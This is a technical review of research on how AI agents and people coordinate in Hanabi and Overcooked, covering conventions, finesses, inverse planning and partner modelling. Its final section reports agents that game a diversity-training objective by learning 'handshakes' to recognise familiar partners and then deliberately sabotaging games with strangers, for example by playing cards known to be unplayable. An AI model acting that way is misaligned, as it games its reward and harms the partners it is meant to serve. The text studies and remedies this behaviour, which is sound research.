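In two-player Hanabi, a player has at most 20 possible moves: five colour hints, five rank hints, five discards and five plays. That is few enough to tabulate how one player responds to the other. In their 2020 paper on other-play, Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games for each agent they examined and calculated how often each move led to each possible reply on the next turn. A hint that gets many different replies probably has no fixed meaning, while one that nearly always leads the partner to play their second card works as an instruction to play it.

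The researchers made such tables for an agent trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method, and for the agent trained the same way that it cooperated with worst. One agent hints the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card in its hand. The other treats that hint as a signal to play its second card. Nothing in the rules connects the fifth colour with either position, so neither agent could infer the other's convention from the game itself. When they play together, a hint intended to get rid of one card can make the partner play a different one and lose a life.

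Other-play randomly swaps the colours during training so that no single colour can acquire a private meaning. This removed conventions based on specific colours, but one agent trained this way still used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Swapping colours doesn't disrupt that rule because it treats them all alike.

These tables are rough because they average over whole games and record only the last move, so a hint that means "play" in one situation and "keep" in another will look vague. They also mix conventions with literal content. Before anyone has played a card, a player who learns that a card is a 1 knows it is playable without any convention. To isolate what the choice of hint added, one has to know what the player would have done from the literal content alone.

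### The convention gap

In Hanabi that can be worked out exactly. Suppose a player knows from earlier hints that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player drew the rest of the hand after those hints and knows nothing about it. Between the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3. This is the worked example that Fukushima and colleagues use:

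| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view, including the stacks | Unseen copies | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The card could be any of eight unseen copies, and three of them fit. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%.

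Suppose the partner now points at this card alone and says "blue". That leaves one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5, so the literal failure probability falls only to 50%, and playing the card on that basis alone would risk one of the team's three lives. A player who takes a colour hint to mean "play this" will play the card, and if the partner follows the same rule, it will be a blue 4.

Hints about one card can also affect the others. If the player knows that another card in the hand is the last unseen red 2, this one can't be. The calculation therefore runs over whole hands:

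p̂ = Σ W(x) over hands x in which the card doesn't fit ÷ Σ W(x) over all hands x

Here x is any hand that agrees with every hint so far, and W(x) is the number of ways to deal it from the unseen cards. The convention gap for a set of N plays is the average of these predictions minus the share of plays that failed:

convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if play i failed and 0 if it succeeded. If 100 plays like the blue one produced two failures, the gap would be 48 percentage points.

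Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on what the game has shown, and the partner's moves depend on the hidden cards only through the moves' literal results, such as which cards a hint points at. Every deal that fits the record of the game is then equally likely, so cards fail as often as counting predicts. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the last condition, but one who prefers to point at playable cards doesn't. So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way.

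The researchers checked the theorem with simulated partners built to meet all three conditions. Over 2.06 million plays, in 12 combinations of partner and player, the gap was −0.01 percentage points, and no combination had a gap measurably different from zero. One subgroup of plays showed a small positive gap that persisted in several follow-up runs but disappeared in a replication of 200,000 games whose design the team had fixed in advance. They never found the cause, but this gap was well under one percentage point, too small to matter for the results below.

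The name "convention gap" is a little misleading, because the gap measures everything that the choice of hint adds, including what a newcomer could work out without a convention. In another simulation, one program pointed at playable cards and the other always played the newest card its partner had just pointed at. Their gap was 15.5 percentage points. But a newcomer might well guess that a partner short of tokens would point at cards worth playing, and under the wider definition used here that is a grounded reading.

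The gap also covers only plays, so it doesn't directly capture conventions about which card to discard or about hints used to make a partner keep a card, although experienced players use both. (The response tables do include discards, which revealed the meaning of the fifth-colour hint.) A gap of zero doesn't prove that the hints carried no extra information. A player who plays only cards that are certain to be playable has a gap of exactly zero with any partner, and positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out.

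### People and agents on one scale

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to games between people, games that people played with three hand-written programs, and self-play games by the off-belief agents. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the rounded figures.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures (%) | Actual failures (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.6 |
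| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1 | 2.2 | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3 | 2.5 | +19.9 |
| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1 | 2.4 | +21.7 |
| People with people | 31.4 | 5.3 | +26.2 |
| People with the program Full | 38.5 | 14.4 | +24.1 |
| People with the program Intentional | 37.9 | 17.6 | +20.2 |
| People with the program Outer | 40.6 | 34.4 | +6.2 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier on the literal evidence, but they fail less often than level-1 agents. People show this pattern even more strongly. They were evidently using something other than the literal odds to choose, because if they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of those plays would have failed, three times as many as actually did.

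A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since the human games averaged 18.5 points and level 5 averaged 24.2. The human players also weren't typical, because their games come from hanab.live, an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, found a similar gap of 27.6 percentage points in a second collection of games from the same community. The gap was still about 22 percentage points for pairs who were nearly strangers, with one game together and at most two games each in the data. They presumably already knew the same system, so a convention can work at a first meeting if both players learned it elsewhere.

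In the games with programs, people's plays failed more often with Outer, which doesn't reason about intentions, than with Full and Intentional, which choose each hint to prompt a particular action. People accepted about the same literal risk with all three, but more than a third of their plays failed with Outer. When someone played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and 8% if it came from either of the others. Two participants made over half of these plays, but the difference remains when every participant counts equally, and among people who played with both Outer and one of the others. People seem to have kept treating Outer's hints as advice to play, even though they often weren't.

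Near-zero gaps need more caution. When seven rule-based programs played one another, their gap was −0.6 percentage points, but 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. Fukushima and colleagues ran into the same problem when they paired five set-ups of language models with a version of Full, in games cut off after 30 rounds. Full beat the literal prediction by 12 to 38 percentage points, so the models' choice of hints conveyed something beyond their literal meaning. But GPT-5.4 played a card that wasn't certain to succeed only six times in 50 games, far too few to tell how it read Full's hints.

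### Which hints carry the extra meaning

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by what hints the player had received about the card. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, with the share of all plays in brackets.

| Situation | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint on the card just before the play | +1.0 (18.1%) | +40.3 (40.4%) | +40.9 (29.0%) |
| Rank hint on the card just before the play | +3.7 (36.9%) | +11.9 (24.3%) | +20.1 (24.5%) |
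| Last hint on the card came earlier | +1.3 (40.6%) | +6.4 (33.7%) | +16.8 (41.1%) |
| No hint on the card, newest in hand | −13.9 (2.0%) | +23.5 (0.8%) | +48.8 (2.9%) |
| No hint on the card, older | −9.8 (2.3%) | +18.3 (0.7%) | +43.2 (2.5%) |

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from the top row, where agents play a card immediately after a colour hint. The hint leaves the card's rank open, so the literal failure probability of these plays averages 41%, but level 5 fails on only 0.8% of them. To a first approximation, then, the agents learn a single rule as the levels rise, that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

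The rule works only if the partner follows it too. Level-1 agents don't consistently use colour hints to mean "play". When a level-5 agent gets a colour hint from a level-1 partner and plays the card immediately, the play fails 13.3% of the time. The pair averages 19.3 points, which is lower than the average for a pair of level-1 agents. Agents at levels 2 to 5 coordinate much better with one another, in all 25 combinations of training runs that Fukushima and Puphal tried for each pair of levels. Each level's conventions appear to build on those of the level below.

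The negative figures for level 1 show that the absence of a hint can also be a cue. If a partner tends to point at playable cards, the cards it doesn't point at are less likely to be playable than counting suggests. Level 1 ignores this and does worse as a result. People playing with Intentional made the same mistake. When they played cards that no hint had pointed at, 87% of the plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 73%.

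At level 5, the gap depends more on what the player knows about the card than on how recent the hint is. The row for earlier hints hides this because it combines fully identified cards, whose gap is always zero, with cards of which the player knows only the colour. When level 5 waits a turn or more before playing a colour-only card, the gap is about 62 percentage points, slightly more than the 56 or 57 for the most common kinds of immediate play. The hint keeps its extra meaning during the wait, and the partner's failure to give any warning may add to it. Fukushima and colleagues found that recency does help predict which card people will play, even after accounting for each card's literal risk.

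The gap also varies with the stage of the game. Level 5's gap is 6.8 percentage points in the first five turns, rises to 36.7 shortly after turn 20, and falls to about 5 near the end. Its actual failure rate stays between 1.9% and 3.2%, so the gap changes because level 5 takes on more or less literal risk. A hint's literal content is probably more useful early and late in the game, because any 1 will usually fit at the start and the player has seen most of the deck by the end. People's gap follows a similar curve, peaking at 39.2 points, but it starts at 18.3 and stays above level 5's late in the game.

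Fukushima and Puphal also report that on the conventions people and agents share, people do no better than level 2. This finding covers only ten of the 21 situations they compared, because they set aside 11 in which the human gap was larger than that of every level. In the remaining ten, human gaps differed from level 1's by 15.9 percentage points on average and from level 2's by 4.1, and they weren't measurably closer to level 5's. But excluding the situations where people do best makes them look more ordinary in the rest. Some of the ten also contain only fully identified cards, where everyone's gap is zero.

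Better evidence comes from three situations in which the partner has just named the colour of the player's newest card. Level 2 has gaps of 47 to 55 percentage points, the gaps at higher levels are barely larger, and people reach 51 or 52. Over all plays made straight after a colour hint, however, people are on a par with level 5, and level 2 is at least ten percentage points lower. So people resemble level 2 in these three situations, but not in their overall use of colour hints.

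### Blocking a convention

A large gap shows where the agents' plays succeed more often than the literal odds predict, but not how much the team depends on those plays. To test this dependence, Fukushima and Puphal forbade certain kinds of play. Whenever a level-5 agent preferred a forbidden play, they had it make its next choice instead, without retraining it.

Forbidding both players to play a card straight after a colour hint lowered the average score from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents mostly waited a turn and then played the card anyway. The share of plays that followed an earlier hint rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays nearly tripled. Banning plays of any card known only by colour instead lowered the score by 5.8 points and shrank the overall gap to 3.5 percentage points.

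Blocking any common play will disrupt a game, so when they tested narrower categories, they also blocked random plays equally often for comparison. The category that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of all plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking, and the difference could be chance. Blocking the eight largest contributors together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking them one at a time add up to 0.77.

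Fukushima and Puphal take this to mean that the agents can replace one convention with another until too many are blocked. The delayed plays support that interpretation. The comparison of points lost is weaker evidence, because the researchers never blocked plays at random as often as they did in the combined test. Ordinary disruption may also grow faster than the number of blocked plays, so some of the extra loss may be unrelated to conventions.

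### The finesse

People differ most from the agents when they play a card that the hint didn't point at. In the hanab.live games, there were 193 cases where people played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal evidence, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but 5.7% did. Level 5 seldom plays an unhinted card after a hint about another one, and when it does, it succeeds about as often as the literal content predicts.

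The human pattern matches the "finesse", a convention that the community teaches: by pointing at one card, a player asks a teammate to play another, whose place in the hand the convention fixes beforehand. Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, describe the standard version, which takes three players. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, the third player holds the red 3, and the second has just drawn the red 2 without knowing it. The finesse then goes as follows:

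1. The first player gives the third a hint that, by their usual conventions, means "play the red 3". If the third player did so now, the card wouldn't fit and the team would lose a life.
2. The second player can see the red 3 and knows it won't fit. A competent teammate wouldn't give a hint that costs a life, so there must be a red 2 about to go down first, and the only place it can be is the second player's own newest card. The second player plays that card unseen.
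3. The third player follows the ordinary convention and plays the red 3, which now fits.

One token has produced two successful plays. The cue that the second player reads is that the hint looks like a mistake.

Hu and colleagues call such a move a self-explaining deviation. They give the example of a woman who rang the emergency services and ordered a pizza. The dispatcher at first told her she had the wrong number, then realised that someone dangerous was in the room. Formally, players start from a shared, known policy called the blueprint. A self-explaining deviation is a pair of actions, one by each of two players, that meets three conditions: the pair has a higher expected reward than the blueprint, the first action is very unlikely under the blueprint, and the second player can choose the response from public knowledge and the first action alone.

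The second player relies on convention to know what the hint would normally mean, but can infer the rest from the rules and from trust that the first player is competent. Two people who share the basic conventions could invent a finesse on the spot, although players on hanab.live are more likely to have learned it.

Such moves are hard for learning algorithms to discover, as a toy problem shows. Alice is on a balcony and Bob stands below by a lever, which either opens a trampoline or releases a tiger. Alice can see which it is, but Bob can see only whether she jumps. Alice would be foolish to jump if Bob never pulls the lever, and Bob has no reason to pull it if she never jumps, so neither gains by changing alone. But if Alice did jump, Bob could infer that the lever opens a trampoline, since she would never jump for a tiger. Only two of 44 training runs with two standard algorithms found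 this solution.

The same difficulty may explain why the level 5 agent lacks the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suggest a cause specific to off-belief learning: the agent at each level reads a hint as if the agent one level below had given it, so the hint can't mean anything that the lower-level agent wouldn't have meant by it. But Hu and colleagues also found no spontaneous finesses by agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder or with other-play, so that can't be the whole explanation.

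They also looked for positions in three-player games that allowed a finesse, forced the first two players to carry out their parts, and checked whether the third would finish it. Level-5 off-belief agents did so 32% of the time, other-play agents 33%, Simplified Action Decoder agents 43%, and a program trained to imitate human games 86%. The third player only has to read the hint as "play", so this tests the ordinary convention rather than the clever inference required of the second player. For most of these agents, a finesse would usually fail even if the second player understood it.

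The researchers added a search procedure, IMPROVISED, to the program that imitates people. It looks for pairs of deviations that both players can work out independently. Without the search, the program almost never began a finesse. With it, the program did so in 264 of 1,000 suitable positions, compared with 52 for an older search method that changes only one player's move at a time. Over full games, the average score rose from 17.8 to 23.5. However, the procedure requires exact knowledge of the teammates' policies and assumes that they are running the same search, so it cannot yet be used to improvise with a stranger.

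## What do agents read from movement, position and carried objects?

In a kitchen where nobody gives hints, an agent can learn its partner's plans only from how the partner cooks. In OvercookedV2's Demo Cook Simple layout, a team can't do well unless one cook learns something from the other's work.

### Learning the recipe from the cooking

In Gessler and colleagues' cooking game, two cooks work in separate rooms and share a pot. The left room has the recipe display, and the right room has the plates and the delivery station. There are two possible recipes, each using three of the same ingredient. A correct soup earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, and the game picks a new recipe after each delivery. Each cook sees only two squares in every direction, so the cook on the right never sees the display. Within that range, a cook can see its partner's position, the direction the partner is facing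 and what it is holding, along with the contents of pots and counters.

The first onion in the pot is a grounded cue to the recipe, because the cook on the left can't earn any reward with the wrong ingredient. An onion in the partner's hands is an earlier but weaker cue, because the partner may still put it down elsewhere. The pot's contents can also be briefly misleading after a delivery, because an onion added before it may belong to the old recipe.

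Agents don't necessarily learn to read a recipe from a partner's cooking in a way that works with strangers. In the Demo Cook Simple layout, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with strangers (cross-play). Other-play, which here swapped the two ingredients at random during training, scored 149 and 47. Self-play agents did even worse with strangers in Test-Time Simple, averaging −81. In that layout the informed cook can't show the recipe by cooking, so each pair has to invent a signal. This may explain why cross-play scores are higher in Demo Cook Simple, but the layouts differ in other ways too.

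Programs written as readable code score much higher, and anyone can inspect how they use cues. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the cooks' policies as code. Each model tested its code in self-play and revised it for up to two hours, and the finished program played without the model's help. In Demo Cook Simple, programs from separate runs of Claude Opus 5 averaged 197 points when paired with each other, one less than in self-play. The same kind of pairing averaged 196 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 191 for GPT-6 Astra.

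In one of the Opus programs, the cook on the left starts an empty pot with the ingredient on the display. The cook on the right checks what is in the pot and fetches more of the same ingredient. If the pot is empty, the right cook waits, and starts cooking alone only if nothing happens for a long time. A GPT-6 Astra program for a wider version of the layout can also infer the recipe from an ingredient the partner is still carrying. When the pot needs one more ingredient and the partner has one, the program doesn't fetch another, on the assumption that the partner will add it. If the pot still hasn't changed after six steps, the program stops waiting.

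The models that wrote these programs had the help of instructions to avoid private conventions and rely on what a cook can observe locally. Some may also have known the benchmark, since Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six of its layouts. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its programs did nearly as well. The programs show how much a cook can learn from a pot and what its partner is holding, but not whether a network trained only by reward would learn to use those cues.

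### Working backwards from a move

Movement is harder to interpret than a carried onion, because a step to the right could be the start of several different errands. One way to choose between them is inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out which moves would achieve it, whereas inverse planning starts from the moves and works out which goal would best explain them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built agents that do this in a game based on Overcooked, where every cook sees the whole kitchen. After each move, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

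1. List the subtasks that a cook could start now, such as chopping a tomato or fetching a plate.
2. Give each one a prior probability, which is higher if the subtask would take less time.
3. For each subtask, use a planner to calculate Q, the value of each possible move towards completing it.
4. Convert these values into the probability that a partner with that subtask would make the move it actually made.
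5. Multiply by the prior and rescale, so that the probabilities of all the subtasks add up to 1. The result serves as the prior for the next move.

The fourth step uses the formula

P(move | subtask) ∝ exp(β × Q)

where β expresses how competent the agent expects its partner to be. At zero, the agent expects random moves, and as β grows, it comes to expect perfect ones.

In an invented example, a partner stands in a corridor with tomatoes three squares to the left and plates six squares to the right. If the prior is inversely proportional to distance, it is 2/3 for tomatoes and 1/3 for plates. Let Q be minus the number of steps a move wastes, so that it is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still, and −2 for a step away, which the partner would have to retrace. If β is 1, a partner who wants a plate is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to step right as one who wants a tomato. Seeing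 a step to the right therefore raises the odds that the partner wants a plate from 1:2 to about 3.7:1.

| Partner's move | Belief in "plates" if β = 1 | Belief in "plates" if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Steps right | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Steps right again | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Stands still | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Steps back left | 0.79 | 0.45 |

When a partner stands still, an observing agent learns nothing about which of two errands the partner is on, because the pause wastes one step on either. An agent that expects a clumsy partner needs more evidence before it decides which errand the partner is on, but is less likely to be misled by a stray step.

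The same calculation applies to carried objects. Cooks in this game can hold only one thing at a time, so a partner who picked up a plate would have to put it down before getting a tomato. Because that would waste several steps, picking up a plate is strong evidence that the partner has a different goal.

Inverse planning uses only the rules of the kitchen and the assumption that agents are roughly competent, so the cues it picks out are grounded, but it can't recognise conventions. In the Stanford block game, Bob uses his first move to signal to Alice by putting a block on the wrong side, and an inverse planner would take this for a mistake.

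Wang and colleagues' agents apply this reasoning to the whole team. Each agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning cooks to subtasks, including assignments where two cooks share a subtask, and acts on the most probable assignment. It also infers its own role only from what everyone has seen it do, which helps the agents reach the same conclusion.

Pairs of these agents benefited mostly from a sensible first guess about who would do what, based on the kitchen alone, and less from reading each other's behaviour. In self-play, they took 35.3 time steps on average to finish a dish. Pairs that kept the same prior but never updated it from anyone's behaviour took 37.6, a difference that could be chance. Pairs that did update, but started with every assignment equally likely, took 50.4. Updating mattered more with three cooks, who averaged 34.5 steps with it and 41.3 without.

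A good first guess is especially valuable in self-play, because both agents make the same one. Wang and colleagues also paired their agents with partners of other types, and the full method again did better than the alternatives. The full method's inferences were also the closest to those of people who watched cooks at work and judged who was doing what.

### Meanings attached to places

An inverse planner starts with a model of the kitchen, whereas a network trained by reward has to learn which cues to use. The network may use any pattern that predicts what its partner will do, including one that exists only because of how researchers present the scene.

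*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with the original set-up of Demo Cook Simple developed extra conventions tied to fixed positions. This finding came from tests of a method that shows each agent where its partner is directing its attention. In the original set-up, the paper says, each cook receives a grid the size of the whole kitchen, with zeros outside its view. The position of the visible patch in the grid depends on where the cook is, so the network can tell exactly which square everyone occupies.

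Other-play doesn't prevent such conventions if it swaps only the ingredients. Suppose a pair has learned that when the informed cook stands on a certain square, its partner should use the upper dispenser. Swapping the labels "onion" and "broccoli" leaves that rule intact, because it depends only on position. Similarly, swapping colours didn't prevent the Hanabi agents from treating a hint of any colour as "play the fifth card".

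Benintendi and colleagues instead gave each cook a small image of its surroundings, centred on the cook. A cook can still recognise a place from nearby walls and counters, but it no longer receives its coordinates directly. With this change, other-play averaged 116.8 in cross-play, compared with the 47 that Gessler and colleagues reported. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to the new view, but they don't treat the two figures as directly comparable. Their agents also used a different network and received images instead of symbols.

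A fairer comparison is between the agents they trained themselves. Ordinary self-play agents with the centred view averaged 104.2 in cross-play, so other-play's lead was only about 13 points, well within the uncertainty of the two averages. That self-play score was also far above the earlier 36. The centred view may therefore have mattered more here than swapping the ingredients. Measuring its effect properly would require scores for the same networks trained on the padded grids, which the paper doesn't give.

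Position can also be a deliberate signal. In another OvercookedV2 layout, a program from Chirra and colleagues' study has the informed cook stand on the left and face left for one recipe, and stand on the right and face right for the other. An inverse planner would interpret this behaviour as idleness. The cook's partner in the study begins without knowing what the signal means. It considers 17 possible readings, including that the behaviour is uninformative, and revises them as deliveries succeed or fail.

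### Keeping track of a partner out of sight

An agent can read a partner's movements or what it is carrying only while the partner is in view. In Demo Cook Simple, Benintendi and colleagues found that the two cooks' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 time steps, and the area both could see averaged 11 squares. A cook that comes back later can still see an onion in the pot, but if it missed its partner carrying the onion past, it has lost that cue.

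Yang and colleagues designed their method, Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP), for kitchens where partners keep walking out of view. It changes which partners an agent trains with and what the agent remembers about them.

The training partners come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded behaviour into a short code and learns to reconstruct the behaviour from it. Sampling new codes produces new partners. But if the network is given only one cook's restricted view of each game, different styles of play can look the same and get similar codes. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a first network on everything that either cook could see, then trained a second network, which had only one cook's view, to produce matching codes. On recordings of unfamiliar partners, the second network's codes distinguished partners better than those of networks trained without the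 first network's codes.

The agent has a separate memory for beliefs about its partner. One belief covers the partner's location, now and at several points up to 20 steps ahead, to the nearest block of four squares. During training, the target for this belief gives 40% of the weight to the area around the partner's true position and 60% to all the places the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. A second belief covers the partner's behaviour, with one part for its next nine actions, where the soonest count most, and another for its longer-term tendencies. The agent learns to form these beliefs from records of where its partners went and what they did, but during play it has only its own view. It learns from reward how to use the beliefs, but reward can't alter the beliefs themselves.

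Yang and colleagues tested PIP on a burrito-making game with four layouts, on Overcooked's Counter Circuit, and on a mining game from the Melting Pot collection. In the mining game, gold gives a reward only if both players mine the same piece within three steps, so they have to meet. The Overcooked kitchen had onions and tomatoes, and an agent had to infer its partner's recipe from the pot and from the dispensers the partner visited.

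| Task | PIP's average score | Best score by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Burrito, Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Burrito, Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Burrito, Forced Coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Burrito, Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 402.3 | 349.6 |
| Melting Pot, mining | 213.5 | 171.3 |

PIP had the highest average in every test, although its lead in Forced Coordination is far too small to be meaningful. For the two cooking games, Yang and colleagues trained the test partners with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, so one might favor washing plates and avoid chopping. An agent can notice such preferences by watching which jobs its partner does. The scores are therefore probably better evidence about grounded cues than about private signals.

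The researchers also tested how much the beliefs contribute. In the Open layout, the baseline method, GAMMA, scored 163.3, and the improved training partners raised this to 181.6. Adding the location belief raised the score to 213.2, adding the behaviour belief instead raised it to 211.0, and adding both raised it to 249.0. When the researchers trained GAMMA's ordinary memory to predict the partner's position and current action, its score fell to 88.7, so the extra training data doesn't explain the gain by itself.

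They also replaced the belief signal with zeros and left the rest of the agent intact. This barely changed the agent's action probabilities while the partner was in view. The effect grew once the partner had left, then shrank again after a long absence, when the agent had little idea where the partner was. Zeroing a signal can disrupt a network whatever the signal contains, but that kind of disruption would probably also appear while the partner was visible. The agent also lost the most reward with the partners that spent the most time out of sight.

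PIP's lead over GAMMA grew when Yang and colleagues repeated the training in the Open layout with nothing hidden from the agent. PIP scored 256.2 and GAMMA 143.3. The lead should have shrunk if PIP's main advantage were keeping track of a hidden partner. Part of the reason it grew may be that the test partners still had restricted views. They may have paused or searched in ways that GAMMA had never encountered in training, though this wouldn't explain why PIP coped so much better. PIP's additions may also help an agent learn a better policy, whether or not it later needs them to find its partner.

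The position-based test in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* is limited because accurately predicting where a partner will be does not always reveal what it will do. For example, a cook who puts an onion in the pot stays on the same square as one who is waiting, so only a prediction of the pot's contents would distinguish them.

The PIP experiments also don't show how much each visible cue contributes. Yang and colleagues hid the orientation channel, which shows facing direction, from the belief memory to prevent it from using that channel as a shortcut, but they report no comparison with the channel left in. They also disrupted the agent's view during play in the Open layout. Blanking the whole view on a fifth of the time steps lowered the average score from 249.0 to 207.1, and scrambling each channel with the same probability lowered it to 187.8.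 But both tests disrupted the agent's view of the stoves and counters as well as its view of the partner.

The researchers also asked 66 people to play the burrito game with PIP, GAMMA and a third method, GOAT. Each person played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which, and saw only the area around their own character. Teams with PIP averaged 476.0 points, compared with 355.7 for GAMMA and 370.4 for GOAT, and 48 of the 66 people ranked PIP first. Participants also rated PIP more predictable, at 4.83 out of 7 on average, against 3.33 and 3.11 for the other two. But nobody played with a version of PIP that lacked the beliefs, so its success could be due as much to the partners it trained with as to anything it inferred about the person in the game.

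## Can agents tell a familiar partner from a stranger by small actions?

Some can, and they need very little to go on. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate the trick with two cooks in Overcooked:

1. One cook leaves a plate in an odd place.
2. A partner from the same training run picks the plate up. A stranger has no reason to, and goes on fetching onions.
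3. The first cook checks the plate. If it has gone, the cook gets on with making soup. If it is still there, the cook spoils the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

Leaving the plate there is a handshake, an action with little effect on the task that lets an agent recognise whether its partner is one it trained with. It takes only a few steps, so the pair's own score barely drops. The signal is purely a convention, because nothing about how the kitchen works connects a misplaced plate with a familiar partner.

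### Why training produces handshakes

The cook spoils games with strangers because its training rewards it for doing so. Researchers who want one agent to cope with many partners often train a varied set of partners for it first, and they need some way to measure variety. Differences in behaviour are a poor guide, since two cooks can take different routes round a counter and still suit exactly the same partners. Sarkar and colleagues instead count a new agent as different if it does badly with the agents they already have. In its simplest form, this kind of training maximises

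J(π, π) − α J(π, π*)

The first term is the new agent's self-play score, which keeps it competent. In the second term, π* is the earlier agent that the new one works best with, so J(π, π*) is its highest cross-play score. The weight α sets how heavily that score counts against the new agent.

The agent is therefore rewarded for doing badly in games with π*. If it can tell those games from self-play, it can play badly only in them and be treated as new while still cooking in an old way. It benefits from learning any cue that distinguishes the two cases, and such a cue can be available as early as the second time step.

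The table gives invented scores for three possible new agents, with α set to 0.5. The mixed-play column is for the remedy explained below, which adds that score to the total with a weight of 1.

| New agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed-play | Total without mixed-play | Total with mixed-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old convention | 200 | 180 | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| Old convention plus a handshake | 195 | 0 | 20 | 195 | 215 |
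| New convention | 200 | 20 | 95 | 190 | 285 |

The remedy lets the agent with the new convention easily beat the agent with the handshake, which would otherwise win despite having found no new way to cook. But if the kitchen allowed no new convention, the agent with the handshake would come out slightly ahead even with the remedy.

### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds the term β J_M(π, π*), where J_M is the mixed-play score and β is its weight. A mixed-play game begins with a stretch of random length in which the program randomly picks, at every step and separately for each cook, whether the new agent or the earlier one chooses the action. The new agent learns nothing from this part. It then controls both cooks for the rest of the game, and the reward counts as it would in self-play.

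An untouched plate no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, because the new agent may be about to control both cooks. If that agent spoils the game then, it loses reward it could have earned. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this works only if repeating the handshake carries a penalty. Otherwise, agents could repeat it at every step and recognise each other again straight after the switch.

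The researchers tested mixed-play in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spots, and in each of two rounds both must move one or two spots. They score by landing on the same spot, and anyone who steps off the line ends the game with a penalty. After training a first agent by self-play, the researchers trained a second to be different from it. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of the games between the two agents, even though doing so can never help. The second agent also scored only 1.62 out of 2 when paired with itself. With β at 0.5, nobody stepped off and the second agent's self-play score was perfect. With β at 1, the two agents coordinated perfectly in 24% of their games, so the second had become too much like the first.

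The researchers then trained four agents to play Overcooked with people. Two learned from sets of eight partners trained to be incompatible, one set with mixed-play and one without. A third learned from eight partners chosen for differences in their actions, and the last trained by self-play alone. Twenty-five people recruited online played two 40-second rounds with each agent in each of two kitchens.

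| Agent | With people, Coordination Ring | With people, Cramped Room | With itself, Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Incompatible partners, no mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 | 3.06 |
| Partners with different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 | 1.90 |
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 | 3.47 |

CoMeDi was clearly the best partner for people, but that doesn't show how much of its lead came from removing handshakes. It also did far better when paired with itself than the agent trained without mixed-play did, so it may just have been better at cooking. Mixed-play also gives the training partners practice in recovering from awkward positions, which could help with people whether or not anyone uses a handshake.

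Sarkar and colleagues also report that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance. They base this on a comparison with eight other people, who played Coordination Ring in person with an expert human partner and averaged 3.25. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### Reinterpreting the past in Hanabi

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found the same behaviour in a game where spoiling is easier to count. For each of four existing agents, they trained new agents to be incompatible with it. As a baseline, they trained agents on a mixture of self-play games and games with the existing agent, and reversed the reward when the existing agent was playing.

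The baseline agents scored nearly 24 points with themselves and almost zero with the agents they had trained against, because they deliberately lost those games. On average, they played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that the revealed information had already shown to be unplayable, and they caused 2.67 of the three lost lives. They also did this with agents they had never met in training, so they had evidently learned to recognise themselves and treat everyone else as a stranger.

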